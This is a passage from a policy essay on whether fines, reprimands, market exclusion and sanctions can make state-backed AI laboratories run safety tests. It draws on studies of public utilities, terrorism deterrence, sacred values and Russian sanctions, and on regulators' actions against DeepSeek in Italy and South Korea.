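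Findings on other public facilities still conflict. Konisky and Teodoro found that public power plants and hospitals broke air pollution rules more often than private ones. In Earnhart and Jacobson's data, the group that included public power plants and hospitals broke water pollution limits less often than private facilities, even though regulators paid the group less attention. The difference may come from the type of pollution or the choice of states, but the published results are not enough to tell.

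Studies of drinking water are similarly mixed. Like Konisky and Teodoro, Fu, Liu and Swallow found more health-related violations at publicly owned systems in *Effectiveness of Public versus Private Ownership*. But they found fewer violations of monitoring and reporting rules at those systems, while Konisky and Teodoro had found more. Earnhart and Jacobson also found that publicly owned sewage plants were more diligent about reporting than private facilities. Public managers may find it easier to file a report than to get money for new equipment.

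Ownership itself seems to make some difference to compliance. The economist Elizabeth Sorensen Montoya found that selling municipal water systems to private companies led to 1.4 fewer violations and a 20 percent fall in an index of regulated contaminants. Comparing the same systems before and after a sale helps to rule out the explanation that public systems serve more difficult places. The comparison does not show that the new owners feared fines more, because they may also have had more money to invest.

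These results show that enforcement can change the conduct of organisations that do not seek a profit, which is somewhat encouraging for the regulation of public AI laboratories. However, a sewage plant has numerical limits and measures its discharges regularly, so its managers know what a regulator will count as a violation. No comparable measure exists for whether a laboratory has tested a model enough. The facilities also answered to regulators in their own country and, in many cases, to local voters who drink the water, while a foreign institute answers to neither.

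### Britain's reprimands for public bodies

In June 2022 Britain's Information Commissioner, John Edwards, who enforces data protection law, began a two-year trial of normally punishing public bodies with published reprimands and reserving fines for the most serious cases. He argued that fining a hospital takes money from the services its patients use, so patients whose data it had lost would suffer twice.

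The reductions were large. The Department for Education received a reprimand instead of a fine of about £10 million for letting a company that checked gamblers' ages use a database of pupils' learning records. Under the same policy, the Police Service of Northern Ireland paid £750,000 instead of £5.6 million after accidentally publishing the names and roles of about 9,500 officers and staff, some of whom feared attacks by paramilitary groups. The regulator estimated that it imposed about £1.2 million in fines during the trial, compared with about £23 million under its usual method.

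The regulator published its review in December 2024 and kept the policy. Central government departments said that published reprimands had got the attention of senior managers, mainly because they feared damage to their reputation and the public's trust. Awareness of the policy was much lower in the rest of the public sector, and some organisations were unsure whether it covered them or what would still lead to a fine. The review does not show that public bodies lost less data, because it relied heavily on their own accounts, and a department that prefers reprimands to fines has a reason to say that reprimands work.

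Critics think the regulator has become too lenient. In 2022 a Ministry of Defence official leaked the details of nearly 19,000 Afghans who had asked to move to Britain, which put them at risk from the Taliban. The government set up a secret relocation scheme that it expected to cost about £850 million. When the leak became public in July 2025, the regulator said it would take no further action, and campaigners and academics later asked Parliament to investigate its record. The scheme's expected cost was nearly 50 times the highest fixed fine under British data protection law, £17.5 million, so a fine would have added little to the ministry's losses. It might have further embarrassed the minister, an effect that Levinson would emphasise.

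Reprimanding a foreign institute has a practical advantage over fining it, because nobody has to collect a reprimand and no ministry can reimburse it. In the running example, the probability of punishment therefore stays at 0.4 instead of falling to 0.2. Running the tests is worthwhile if the institute's leaders would give up more than 25 million euros to avoid the reprimand. That is a large sum, equal to a quarter of a 100 million euro grant. Leaders are more plausibly willing to give up that much if their institute depends on its scientific standing to recruit researchers and find foreign partners. A military laboratory that publishes nothing would have much less to lose.

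## Offenders who are not moved by money

Fines can deter a national AI laboratory that has no interest in profit, because the laboratory still needs money to pursue its mission and a fine takes some of it away. This is true even if its leaders believe that their country's security or its place in science depends on their work.

### A mission on a fixed budget

Suppose an institute has a budget of *B* euros and wants to produce as much science as it can. Each euro of research spending buys *k* units of science. If the institute runs the tests, which cost *c*, it produces *k*(*B* − *c*). If it skips them, it pays a penalty *F* with probability *p* and produces *k*(*B* − *p* × *F*) on average. Running the tests yields more science when

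*k*(*B* − *c*) > *k*(*B* − *p* × *F*)

*k* and *B* cancel, leaving *c* < *p* × *F*, the same condition as for a firm. How highly the institute values science makes no difference, because the tests and the fine both take money from the same research.

In the running example, the tests cost 10 million euros, and the institute has a 0.4 chance of paying a fine if it skips them. With a budget of 100 million, running the tests leaves 90 million for research. If the fine is 20 million, skipping the tests leaves 92 million on average, so the institute skips them. If the fine is 50 million, skipping them leaves 80 million on average, so it runs them. The firm made the same choices at the same two fines.

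The institute may even be slightly easier to deter. It would cut its least useful projects first, so a large fine would do disproportionately more damage than a small one. If scientific output grows with the square root of spending, the fine needed to make the tests worthwhile falls from 25 million euros to about 24 million.

A mission can also include avoiding harm. If the leaders of a public health laboratory would give up 8 million euros of research to spare patients the risk from an untested model, the fine only has to make up the remaining 2 million of the tests' cost. A fine above 5 million would then be enough.

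### When time is worth more than money

The tests also delay the release by three months. If the leaders would give up *D* euros of research to avoid that delay, they run the tests only when

*c* + *D* < *p* × *F*

The institute cannot pay more than its annual budget of 100 million euros, so with *p* at 0.4 its expected penalty cannot exceed 40 million. If its leaders value avoiding the delay at more than 30 million, no fine it could pay will deter them. If only half of all penalties reach the institute, *p* falls to 0.2 and that threshold drops to 10 million, a tenth of the annual budget, so even a fairly modest sense of urgency would outweigh any fine.

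Companies also race, and a late release can cost them customers. But the firm with 10 billion euros of turnover faces an expected fine of up to 120 million under the EU AI Act, so it would accept a delay that cost it up to 110 million. If a delay would cost it more than that, regulators can raise the fine.

If the ministry supplies whatever the institute asks for, neither a fine nor the tests take money from its research. This is the extreme case of Kornai's soft budget constraint. Only the delay from testing still matters to the institute, so a regulator could threaten a delay of its own, such as suspending the model's release. With a 0.4 chance of suspension, the threat outweighs a three-month testing delay if the suspension would last more than seven and a half months. A foreign regulator could usually suspend release only in its own market.

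### Punishment that provokes defiance

These calculations assume that punishment does not make the offender more determined. Research on terrorism has tested that assumption under extreme conditions. *The Impact of British Counterterrorist Strategies on Political Violence in Northern Ireland* (LaFree, Dugan and Korte, 2009) estimates how each of six British measures against Irish republican violence between 1969 and 1992 changed the risk of another attack.

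Three of the six British measures against republican violence raised the risk of attacks, according to a summary by the Crime and Justice Research Alliance. These were the detention of nearly 2,000 suspects, a policy of treating jailed republicans as ordinary criminals and handing security to local police, and the killing of three members of the Irish Republican Army (IRA) in Gibraltar. Two had no apparent effect. Only Operation Motorman, which used more than 30,000 troops, lowered the risk. Even that is doubtful evidence of deterrence. The troops retook districts that republicans had barricaded against the army, so the IRA may have attacked less because it had lost its safe areas.

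The effect of any one measure is hard to isolate in such studies, because governments act when violence is already rising and other events also affect the level of violence. Less than six months after the mass detentions began, for example, British soldiers shot dead 13 unarmed civilians in Londonderry, which angered many of the same people.

Dugan and Chenoweth (2012), in *Moving Beyond Deterrence*, compiled 6,070 Israeli government actions from 1987 to 2004 instead of relying on a few dramatic events. They found the actions by searching 243,448 Reuters articles with software and checking the results by hand. They scored each action on a seven-point scale from full concessions to deadly force. They compared the number of repressive and conciliatory actions towards Palestinians each month with the number of Palestinian attacks the next month, allowing for attacks in the four previous months.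 The data covered 1,208 attacks.

Repression did not reduce attacks in any period. During the Second Intifada, the Palestinian uprising that began in 2000, each additional repressive action was followed by about 2 percent more attacks the next month, and each additional conciliatory action by about 5 percent fewer.

The case for conciliation is weaker in the earlier years. Additional concessions are estimated to have reduced attacks only after about seven a month during the first uprising, and about twelve a month during the peace process of the 1990s. Israel averaged four a month in the first period and ten in the second. Below the thresholds, more concessions went with more attacks, perhaps because Palestinians doubted that Israel was sincere. Israel also took at least one repressive action every month, so the data cannot show what would have happened without any punishment. Dugan and Chenoweth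 still thought it was probably important to punish people who broke the law.

Some research has found that harsh measures can work. In Chechnya, indiscriminate violence by the authorities cut insurgent attacks by about 24 percent over three months. Suicide attacks fell after Israel demolished the homes of attackers' families, but rose sharply after demolitions that were not punishment for an attack.

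Defiance also affects the arithmetic of a fine. Suppose a foreign fine wins the institute's leaders approval at home that is worth *b* to them. They then run the tests when

*c* < *p* × (*F* − *b*)

If *b*, the value of the approval, is 10 million euros, the fine must exceed 35 million instead of 25 million. If that value instead grows by 40 cents for every euro of the fine, the fine must exceed about 42 million. No fine works if the approval is always worth more than the fine. Turkey put a convicted Halkbank manager in charge of the Istanbul stock exchange, which looks like a reward of this kind.

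### Values that people refuse to sell

Becker's model assumes that a large enough material gain or loss would sway any offender. Some psychologists think people hold "sacred values", which they will not trade for any material benefit. Ginges, Atran and colleagues tested this in *Sacred bounds on rational resolution of violent political conflict* (2007), with 601 Israeli settlers, 535 Palestinian refugees and 719 Palestinian students. The researchers first identified people who rejected a compromise however much their side would gain. These "moral absolutists" made up 46 percent of the settlers, 54 percent of the students and more than 80 percent of the refugees.

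Each person then responded to one of three versions of a peace deal. In one experiment, the basic version for settlers had Israel give up 99 percent of the West Bank. The second version added a billion dollars a year from the United States for 100 years. The third offered no money but had the Palestinians give up their claim to return to land inside Israel.

Offering money made absolutists angrier and more supportive of violent opposition, though it softened people who merely disliked the compromise. A sacrifice by the other side softened the absolutists, and among settlers it cut the odds of intense support for a violent response by three quarters.

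The deals were hypothetical, and the researchers measured feelings and opinions, not conduct. They also offered people money, whereas a fine takes it away. Dehghani, Atran and colleagues (2010), in *Sacred values and conflict over Iran's nuclear program*, also tested threats, on a subject much closer to AI. They asked 1,418 Iranians about a deal in which both Iran and Israel would give up nuclear energy. One version added $40 billion for Iran, and another warned of more United Nations sanctions if Iran refused.

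Fourteen percent of these Iranians said that Iran should not stop its nuclear energy programme however great the benefits. Among them, both the money and the threat lowered approval of the deal and made people more likely to say it would anger Iranians. Neither affected the answers of the other 86 percent. The programme was only a few decades old, so a technology can apparently become sacred quite quickly. The Iranian government had encouraged this by presenting nuclear energy as an inalienable right.

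The evidence is thin. The fall in approval was statistically significant only because the researchers used a one-sided test, which checks for a fall but not a rise. A second survey, about nuclear weapons, found no backlash, but only 75 of its respondents held the programme sacred, too few to be conclusive. Most of those surveyed were men with degrees, and almost half lived abroad.

Iran's later conduct is also consistent with ordinary bargaining. As sanctions tightened, Iran enriched more uranium, which Dehghani and colleagues took as support for their findings. But five years after their paper, Iran accepted strict limits on its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. The agreement let it keep some enrichment, so its leaders did not have to give up the right they had called inalienable.

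Leaders may be more pragmatic than their supporters, but they may also be more committed. Atran and Axelrod, in *Reframing Sacred Values*, interviewed leaders in the Israeli-Palestinian conflict to compare their answers with the public's. Ginges and colleagues quote a Hamas spokesman who wanted an Israeli apology for 1948 before discussing the right of return. His demand could have reflected a sacred value or been an opening position in a negotiation. In the Iranian survey, people who held nuclear energy sacred were closer to the regime than other respondents, which suggests that such views are more common among the officials who run a national programme than among the public.

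Brain scans have not settled whether people weigh costs and benefits when their sacred values are at stake. *Neuroimaging ‘will to fight’ for sacred values* reports that supporters of Lashkar-et-Taiba, a militant group, had less activity in a brain region linked to deliberate control when they made choices about sacred values. This could mean they were weighing costs and benefits less, but many kinds of thinking use that region. *What Sustains Wars*, a review of the wider research, argues that material rewards or punishments could backfire with the most committed fighters, but also notes that groups weigh costs and benefits when they compete for power and resources.

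### Small fines that become prices

Fines can also fail with people who are not committed to a cause. Gneezy and Rustichini (2000), in *A Fine is a Price*, studied ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, where some parents collected their children late and a teacher had to wait with them. After four weeks of observation, six randomly chosen centres began charging 10 shekels, about $2.70, for each child collected more than ten minutes late. They dropped the fine at the start of week 17. The other four centres changed nothing.

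| Late collections per centre per week | Weeks 1–4, before the fine | Weeks 5–16, during the fine | Weeks 17–20, after the fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six centres with the fine | 8.0 | 16.4 | 18.7 |
| Four centres without it | 10.0 | 9.2 | 8.3 |

Lateness doubled under the fine and stayed high after it ended. Gneezy and Rustichini offered two explanations and could not rule out either. Parents may have feared that the centre would eventually do something serious, such as exclude their child, until they learned from the fine that nothing worse would happen. Or they may have felt guilty about keeping a teacher waiting until the fine turned the extra time into a service they could buy. The extra time was cheap, since a babysitter charged 15 to 20 shekels an hour.

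Later work has raised doubts about how common the effect is. Other researchers gave people similar choices about day care and tax in online surveys. Fines reduced bad behaviour, and people went back to their old habits once the fines ended. Surveys record only what people say they would do, but the original experiment covered just ten centres. Gneezy and Rustichini accepted that a large enough fine would reduce lateness, and Shimshack and Ward found that real fines on American paper mills reduced pollution.

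Scientists at a public laboratory may feel obliged to test a model thoroughly, or the director may worry about how a regulator would react to an unsafe release. A small fixed penalty could weaken both restraints. The daily payments that the EU's AI Office can now charge carry this risk, because they look like a fee for continuing without the tests and, over a year, would cost the laboratory at most half as much as the tests. Regulators could reduce the risk by raising the charge over time and keeping the option of blocking the model.

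### What committed groups still have to lose

A fine is only one kind of threat, and committed people usually value other things that a government can affect. In *Deterring Terrorism* (2006), the political scientists Robert Trager and Dessislava Zagorcheva argued that a terrorist group that cares deeply about a political goal is vulnerable to threats against that goal, even if its members are willing to die. They were answering sceptics who said that terrorists were irrational, were impossible to find, and valued their cause above anything a state could threaten.

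Threatening to oppose a group's goals deters it only if the government would treat the group better for holding back. If the government opposes everything the group wants regardless, the group loses nothing by attacking. The main example is the Moro Islamic Liberation Front, which was fighting for self-rule in the southern Philippines. The Front wanted peace talks and did not want the United States to join the war against it, so it publicly distanced itself from groups linked to al-Qaeda. This is only one case, and some of the Front's commanders reportedly kept up those links in private.

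Trager and Zagorcheva also pointed out that a terrorist network includes financiers, suppliers and supporters, many of whom have more to lose than the fighters. In a review of such efforts, NSI (2024), an American research company, likewise stressed that governments need to define the level at which they are trying to exert influence. Israel has used a version of this approach, pressing actors it could attack directly to restrain armed groups that were harder to reach (Kirchofer 2017, *Managing Non-State Threats with Cumulative Deterrence-by-Denial*).

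For an AI laboratory, the equivalent would be to put pressure on the ministry that funds it. The ministry controls the laboratory's budget, so it can restrain the laboratory more easily than a weak government can restrain a militia. But the ministry also wants the laboratory to succeed, so the pressure has to threaten something the ministry wants more than an early release.

Dugan and Chenoweth proposed rewarding people for holding back, as well as punishing them. If the institute expects a reward *G* with probability *q* for running the tests, it runs them when

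*c* < *p* × *F* + *q* × *G*

Allowing for the difficulty of collection, the institute's expected fine under the EU AI Act was at most 3 million euros. A guaranteed reward worth more than 7 million, such as time on a foreign supercomputer, would therefore make the tests worthwhile, and unlike a fine, it would not have to be collected through a court. If the institute thought it had only an even chance of receiving the reward, the reward would have to be worth more than 14 million.

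### Laboratories and militant groups

Some laboratory leaders share the militants' commitment, and punishment by a rival may well provoke defiance. The Chinese Academy of Sciences countersued after Missouri's judgment, but it also hired American lawyers, as a company would. Defiance probably depends on who imposes the penalty. A Chinese laboratory might win praise at home for defying a fine from Washington, while the Swiss universities behind Apertus would have little to gain at home from defying one from Brussels.

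Directors of state AI laboratories differ from members of the IRA more than they resemble them. IRA members already risked prison or death in their own country, so one more penalty changed little. Laboratory directors act lawfully at home, and their government can advance or end their careers. They also have to plan around a budget and protect their scientific reputation, which a reprimand could damage. Scientists embarrassed by a penalty could leave for a private company, which would slow the laboratory's work even if the ministry reimbursed the fine.

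The demand also differs. The Iranians who resisted both money and threats were considering whether their country should give up nuclear energy altogether, while the institute in the example only has to run tests and release its model three months later. Someone who considers a national AI programme sacred could accept that as a way to make the programme better, though probably not if the order came from a country racing to build the same thing. The research on sacred values therefore applies more to attempts to stop a programme than to attempts to make it safer.

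None of the research on militants tested fines. The closest evidence on how fines would affect state-backed AI developers is still Earnhart and Jacobson's study of American public facilities, but those facilities were not competing with rivals.

Among state-backed developers, a military laboratory most resembles a militant group. Its government may judge it by whether it stays ahead of the country imposing the penalty. Its director could cite a foreign fine as proof that that country is worried, and ask for a larger budget.

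## Exclusion from foreign markets

Under a market-access penalty, a country bars a foreign developer's products or orders their removal. The developer's government can reimburse a fine, but it cannot replace the users lost abroad. The country imposing the penalty acts only on its own territory, so it does not have to collect money from a foreign state or seize that state's property.

The authority normally first orders the developer to stop supplying the product. If the developer refuses, the authority needs help from companies it can reach. App stores can remove the app, internet providers can block the website, cloud companies can stop hosting the model, and distributors can stop selling products that contain it. These companies usually do business in the country, so they have a reason to obey even if the developer has none.

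Let *V* be the value that the developer's leaders place on access to the market. If skipping the tests leads to exclusion with probability *p*, they run the tests when

*c* < *p* × *V*

In the running example, the tests cost 10 million euros and *p* is 0.4, so the threat of exclusion deters a developer only if it values access at more than 25 million euros. A company would value access mainly for the profits. An institute that gives its model away has no profits to lose, so whether the threat deters it depends on how much its leaders care about having foreign users.

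### The European Commission's powers

Under Article 93 of the EU AI Act, the Commission can ask the provider of a general-purpose model to comply with its duties, reduce a systemic risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can ask a provider to reduce a systemic risk only if an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern". The AI Office may talk to the provider before the Commission makes a request, and the Commission can make a provider's promises to reduce a systemic risk binding.

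Removing a model still depends on the provider's cooperation. Article 93 does not mention app stores or hosts, and the sanction for ignoring a request is a fine, which may not deter a foreign institute. Article 93, like the Act's other rules, may not apply to a non-commercial release.

National authorities have stronger powers over AI systems such as chatbots. They enforce the Act under the EU's general regulation on product checks, as the law firm Orrick (2024) explains. That regulation lets them require internet companies to block a website if nothing else would remove a serious risk. They could therefore block a foreign institute's chatbot without the institute's cooperation, but they could not so easily block the model behind it.

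*Article 54* requires providers outside the EU to appoint a representative inside it before they put a general-purpose model on the market. The representative checks that the provider has met its duties, keeps the technical documents for ten years and answers the AI Office's questions. This gives the AI Office an address in the EU to write to, whereas Missouri struggled to deliver court papers to Chinese state bodies. A representative who has reason to think the provider is breaking the rules must resign and tell the AI Office why. Open-source models are exempt unless they pose a systemic risk, so the Swiss universities behind Apertus probably need no representative, even though Switzerland is outside the EU.

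### How a ban brought Taishan Gypsum back to court

The Commission's powers over models are still new, so the best evidence that exclusion can change a state-controlled company's behavior comes from a dispute about building materials. Between 2005 and 2008, builders put defective Chinese drywall into thousands of American homes, mostly in five southern states. Homeowners said it gave off fumes that corroded metal and made people ill. Taishan Gypsum was one of the manufacturers. According to Global Gypsum's *CNBM unit banned from conducting business in US*, BNBM owned 65 percent of Taishan, and the state-controlled China National Building Material (CNBM) owned 45.2 percent of BNBM.

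Taishan argued that American courts had no power over it, lost on appeal and then stopped appearing. In July 2014 Judge Eldon Fallon held it in contempt and ordered it to pay $55,000, as McGill (2014) reported in *Chinese Drywall Maker Ordered to Pay $55,000, Stop Doing Business in U.S.* The sum was trivial, but he also barred Taishan and its affiliates from doing business in the United States until they took part in the case. According to Insurance Journal (2014), the penalty for breaking the ban was 25 percent of that year's profits.

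Taishan returned in early 2015 and paid a judgment of about $2.7 million that it had been ignoring. By July, a New Orleans law firm was representing Taishan, BNBM and CNBM, according to the transcript of the court's *Monthly Status Conference* (2015). Bloomberg Law's *Chinese Drywall Maker to Settle Toxicity Claims for $248 Million* (2019) reports that the homeowners' lawyers filed a $248 million settlement with Taishan and its affiliates on 20 August 2019. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Louisiana gave it final approval on 10 January 2020.

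The affiliates' interests probably explain much of this. Taishan could have avoided the 25 percent penalty by staying out of the United States, where it had little prospect of selling drywall. Other companies in the group had more to lose. In 2016 China Jushi, a fibreglass maker whose largest shareholder was CNBM, announced a $300 million factory in South Carolina. CNBM's effective share of Taishan was only about 29 percent (65 percent of 45.2 percent), so giving up the American market for the whole group to protect Taishan from a lawsuit made little sense. No published internal documents confirm this reasoning.

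The ban does not fully explain the settlement. It required Taishan only to take part in the case, and doing so cost far less than $248 million. Taishan settled more than four years after it returned to the case, when it faced the ordinary risk of losing a large class action. Its state-owned parent, CNBM Group, got out of the litigation in 2016 by pleading immunity, though the settlement also covered drywall attributed to it, according to *Chinese Drywall Companies Reach $248M Settlement with Homeowners*.

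A similar ban might work on an AI laboratory that belongs to a commercial group with foreign sales. A ministry's research institute usually does not belong to such a group. The state may own banks and factories that do business abroad, but the Bancec rule would make it hard for an American court to punish them for the institute's conduct.

### DeepSeek in Italy

DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, was a private company funded by a hedge fund when foreign regulators began to act against it in January 2025. It is still a useful test of exclusion from foreign markets because its chatbot was free and it published its models' weights, so it had few foreign earnings to protect.

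On 28 January 2025 Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, asked DeepSeek what it did with Italians' personal data. The company replied the next day that it had not entered the Italian market and did not plan to, that it had removed its app from Italian app stores, and that EU data protection law did not apply to it. In its *Provvedimento del 30 gennaio 2025*, the Garante noted that people who had already registered could still use the website, and ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' data immediately.

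DeepSeek withdrew its app in Italy before the Garante, the data protection authority, issued its order, but the website seems to have stayed open. On 10 December 2025, more than ten months after the order, officials at Italy's competition authority asked the chatbot how it was and received a reply, which they reproduced in a decision (AGCM, 2025). Christakis and Raj (2026), in *DeepSeek One Year Later*, report that the Garante's order was still in force in January 2026. ECC-Net Italia states in *Antitrust launches investigation into DeepSeek over lack of disclosure on hallucinations* that DeepSeek had won reinstatement by making commitments on data protection, but it may have confused DeepSeek with ChatGPT, which Italy blocked and readmitted in 2023.

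In February 2025 DeepSeek added a European section to its privacy policy. There it explained its legal grounds for using personal data, set out users' rights and disclosed that it stored the data in China.

The company cooperated more in a separate consumer protection case. In April 2025 AGCM wrote to DeepSeek because its chatbot warned users only briefly, and in English, about "hallucinations", false statements that chatbots invent. DeepSeek did not reply, so AGCM published the notice in June. By September the company had hired lawyers in Milan, attended a hearing and filed a list of commitments, *Formulario impegni* (2025). DeepSeek promised a permanent warning in Italian below the chat box, extra warnings on medical, legal and financial answers, Italian terms of use, staff training in Italian consumer law and work to reduce hallucinations in its models.

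AGCM, Italy's competition authority, made DeepSeek's promises binding in December 2025 without finding that the company had broken the law. It can fine DeepSeek between 10,000 and 10 million euros for a breach and order a suspension of up to 30 days for repeated breaches. The authority reported in April 2026 that the Italian warnings were in place (*The Italian Competition Authority secures transparent information on “hallucination” risks*, 2026).

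DeepSeek told AGCM, Italy's competition authority, that it had no premises outside China and did not advertise in Italy. A fine would therefore have been hard to collect, and the company had little Italian business to protect, yet it cooperated. But most of its promises required little effort, and outsiders cannot easily tell whether it is doing more about hallucinations than it would have done anyway.

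### DeepSeek in South Korea

South Korea obtained the most changes. DeepSeek launched its app there on 15 January 2025, and by the end of the month it had admitted to the privacy regulator that it had not taken Korean law into account. On 15 February it withdrew the app from the Korean stores at the regulator's suggestion, although existing users could carry on. Before the app returned on 28 April, DeepSeek had:

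- given users a way to refuse the use of their prompts for training
- stopped sending prompts to Volcano Engine, an affiliate of TikTok's owner ByteDance, which it had been doing without users' consent
- added age checks, which Radio Free Asia's *China’s DeepSeek transferred South Korean user info overseas* (2025) reports were missing at launch
- appointed a local representative and published a privacy policy in Korean

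The regulator let the app return before verifying that Volcano had deleted the prompts it already held, according to Asia Business Daily's *DeepSeek Resumes App Downloads in Korea After Two Months*. DeepSeek continued to send some personal data to three companies in China and one in the United States, but it now disclosed this and let users refuse. In January 2026 the European version still did not let users opt out of training.

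Christakis and Raj suggest that DeepSeek took South Korea more seriously because its regulator had a record of tough enforcement, including an order to destroy an AI model, and had stricter rules on local representatives. They also think South Korea may have been a more valuable market than any single European country, but they give no figures.

DeepSeek's compliance with European regulators may have depended on what they demanded. In May 2025 Greece's data protection authority ordered the company to appoint a representative in the EU, and it did so within a week. That same month Berlin's authority asked it to stop sending Germans' data to China, meet the EU's conditions for such transfers, or leave the German app stores. DeepSeek did none of these. In June the Berlin authority reported the app to Apple and Google as illegal content, but its notices were not binding and both companies kept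 the app in their German stores.

DeepSeek thus accepted demands that it could meet with a document, a warning or a small software change, and ignored one that might have required it to move its servers. The tests in the running example are expensive and slow, so they are more like Berlin's demand than Greece's.

### Bans on government devices

Many governments, including those of Australia, Belgium, Canada, the Czech Republic, Japan and the Netherlands, restricted DeepSeek only on their own staff's devices or networks, as did several American agencies and states. Christakis and Raj report no changes to the product in response. The governments generally did not offer to readmit DeepSeek if it changed something, so the bans kept it out of government offices but gave the company little reason to behave differently.

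The US Department of Energy went further in August 2025 by also banning DeepSeek's downloadable models from its devices. It could do this because it controls those devices, but a regulator does not control the public's computers.

### Copies on other people's servers

DeepSeek's licence lets anyone run, change or sell its R1 model, so people can keep using copies even if a regulator blocks the company's app and website. A recall would do little, because the developer can delete the files from its own page but not from other people's computers. Downloads of DeepSeek models from Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, rose by 960 percent in the nine months after R1's release, according to American government figures that Christakis and Raj cite. R1 had made the company famous, so downloads might have risen even more without the bans.

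Copies of a model matter less if the regulator is concerned about privacy. A copy on an Italian server can run without sending anyone's data to China, and India's technology minister suggested hosting DeepSeek on Indian servers for that reason. But if the developer skipped safety tests, every copy has the same untested capabilities.

Suppose the institute's leaders value their European users at 40 million euros. With a 0.4 chance of complete exclusion, their expected loss is 16 million, so they run the tests. If 60 percent of those users could switch to copies, and the leaders value the users who switch just as much as before, exclusion costs only 16 million and the expected loss falls to 6.4 million. The institute then skips the tests, even if it also faces the highest expected fine, 3 million.

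People may still run free copies of an open-weight model after a country excludes its developer. These copies preserve the developer's influence more than its income, because their users pay it nothing. A company that sells access through its own servers loses those sales even if copies remain in use. Open weights therefore weaken exclusion most against developers that care least about money.

Regulators could still restrict some access to a model with public weights by acting against hosting companies that do business in their countries. The full version of DeepSeek's R1 has 671 billion parameters, far too many for an ordinary computer, so most people who want to use it need a host. Smaller versions would remain easy to run at home.

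### What a mission-driven developer still loses

Even if copies of its model survive, the developer no longer sees users' conversations, which DeepSeek had used for training, and it cannot update the versions they run. A developer that wants to shape what people read also loses control over its model, because whoever hosts a copy can retrain it.

How much influence a government loses when foreign markets exclude its AI models depends on where it wants influence. Microsoft, which competes with DeepSeek, estimated the company's market share at 89 percent in China, 56 percent in Belarus, 43 percent in Russia and 18 percent in Ethiopia, but found low use in North America and Europe. Christakis and Raj attribute the low Western figures partly to regulators, but DeepSeek's app was still available in much of Europe, and ChatGPT was already well established there. Microsoft also found that some Chinese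 phones come with DeepSeek installed, so a ban that relied on Apple and Google would not affect their owners. A government that mainly wants its models used in Africa could accept exclusion from Europe without losing much of the influence it wants.

Exclusion can also deprive a developer of partners. Toyota, Mitsubishi Heavy Industries and several Australian telecoms companies barred their employees from using DeepSeek after governments acted against it. Virginia bans DeepSeek from state devices and networks, including those of public universities, where a foreign laboratory might look for research partners. Like a reprimand, such losses matter most to laboratories that want foreign users and partners, as Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute and the Swiss universities probably do.

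## What sanctions did to state-owned enterprises

A ban on a developer's product closes one market to it, while economic sanctions can also cut a foreign firm off from loans, supplies and payments. Between 2014 and 2020 the United States imposed sanctions on more than a thousand Russian companies, many of them state-owned or run by people close to the government. Economists have since studied these companies' accounts, which offer the best evidence of how a foreign penalty affects a firm that its own government wants to save.

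Sanctions can hurt a state-owned firm without hurting the state, and even when they hurt both, neither may change its conduct. They deter only if they change conduct, but most of the research measures the damage to firms.

### Sanctions on chosen companies

After Russia annexed Crimea in 2014, Western governments sanctioned particular firms and people instead of embargoing the whole country. The United States used two main kinds of sanctions. Blocking sanctions froze a firm's assets in the United States and banned Americans from dealing with it. Sectoral sanctions mostly barred Americans from making long-term loans to a firm. Both covered companies at least half owned by a sanctioned firm. Sberbank, which makes the GigaChat models, was among the banks that lost access to long-term Western loans.

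Economists usually estimate the effect of sanctions by comparing changes at sanctioned firms with changes at similar firms that were not sanctioned. If revenue fell by 30 percent in the first group and 10 percent in the second, they attribute the 20-point gap to the sanctions. This removes the effect of anything that hit both groups equally, such as the collapse in the oil price that began the same year. The estimates are relative, so a sanctioned firm that shrank can still appear to have gained if the comparison firms shrank more.

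### The firms that the state protected

In *The Sword and the Shield*, Ahn and Ludema (2017) modelled why a government might protect, or "shield", a sanctioned firm. In their model, a sanction raises a firm's costs by cutting it off from foreign inputs. The firm sells to private customers and to its own government. If private sales alone would keep it in business, it bears the whole loss on those sales. If it would otherwise close and the government wants its products enough, the government pays more for them to keep it open.

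Suppose an arms maker would lose $20 million a year on private sales alone, but its government values the weapons it buys at $100 million more than they cost to make. The firm and the government together gain $80 million if the firm survives, and they divide that gain through the contract price. A sanction then costs the firm another $30 million, which reduces the joint gain to $50 million. If they divide the gain evenly, each is $15 million worse off. If the government has all the bargaining power, it takes the whole gain and so bears the whole $30 million loss. If the sanction cost more than $80 million, the government would let the firm close.

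In this model, shielding protects the firm's profits but does not raise its production. Its inputs still cost more, so it produces less than before.

Ahn and Ludema then looked for the same pattern in company accounts from 2012 to 2016. Ahn (2022, in a talk also called *The Sword and the Shield*) described a sample of 80,902 companies in 77 countries. Of these, 545 were under sanctions and another 2,392 were subsidiaries of sanctioned companies. Compared with firms in the same country and industry, sanctioned firms lost about a quarter of their revenue, half of their assets and a third of their staff.

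Sanctions had no net effect on the revenue or chances of survival of firms that the Russian government had officially listed as strategic, such as defence companies and the largest banks. These firms lost only about half as much in assets and staff as other sanctioned firms did. However, only 40 of the sanctioned firms were on these lists. The lists were created or updated in 2015, after the first sanctions, so they may include firms that the government had already decided to rescue.

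### Firms that gained on their rivals

Nigmatulina (2023), in *Sanctions and Misallocation. How Sanctioned Firms Won and Russia Lost*, used accounts from about 600,000 Russian firms between 2012 and 2020 to compare sanctioned firms with others in the same narrow industry. On average, sanctioned firms had 32 percent more capital (buildings, machinery and equipment) and 20 percent more revenue after sanctions than if they had followed the same trend as the others. The gain in capital was about 27 percent for private firms and 52 percent for state-owned ones.

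These figures come from the latest version, a set of slides from July 2023. Nigmatulina put the average gain in capital at 38 percent in a May 2023 draft, and a 2022 version gave 60 percent for state-owned firms. Part of the gap arises because the slides report a change in logarithms as a percentage, and their 32 percent converts to about 37 percent. The direction of the result was the same in every draft.

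Government support seems to explain much of the gain. Sanctioned firms became about five percentage points more likely to supply the state, the value of their government contracts rose by about 31 percent, and their short-term loans grew by about 10 percent. The United States sanctioned the businessman Arkady Rotenberg in 2014, and the next year his construction company won a 223-billion-ruble contract to build a bridge to Crimea. Sberbank sold a significant amount of new debt to Russia's central bank.

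For sanctioned firms, state ownership may matter less to revenue than importance to the state. In the May draft, firms on the government's strategic lists gained about 25 percent more revenue than other sanctioned firms, while ownership made no clear difference after accounting for the lists. The sample was too small to separate the effects of ownership and listing reliably.

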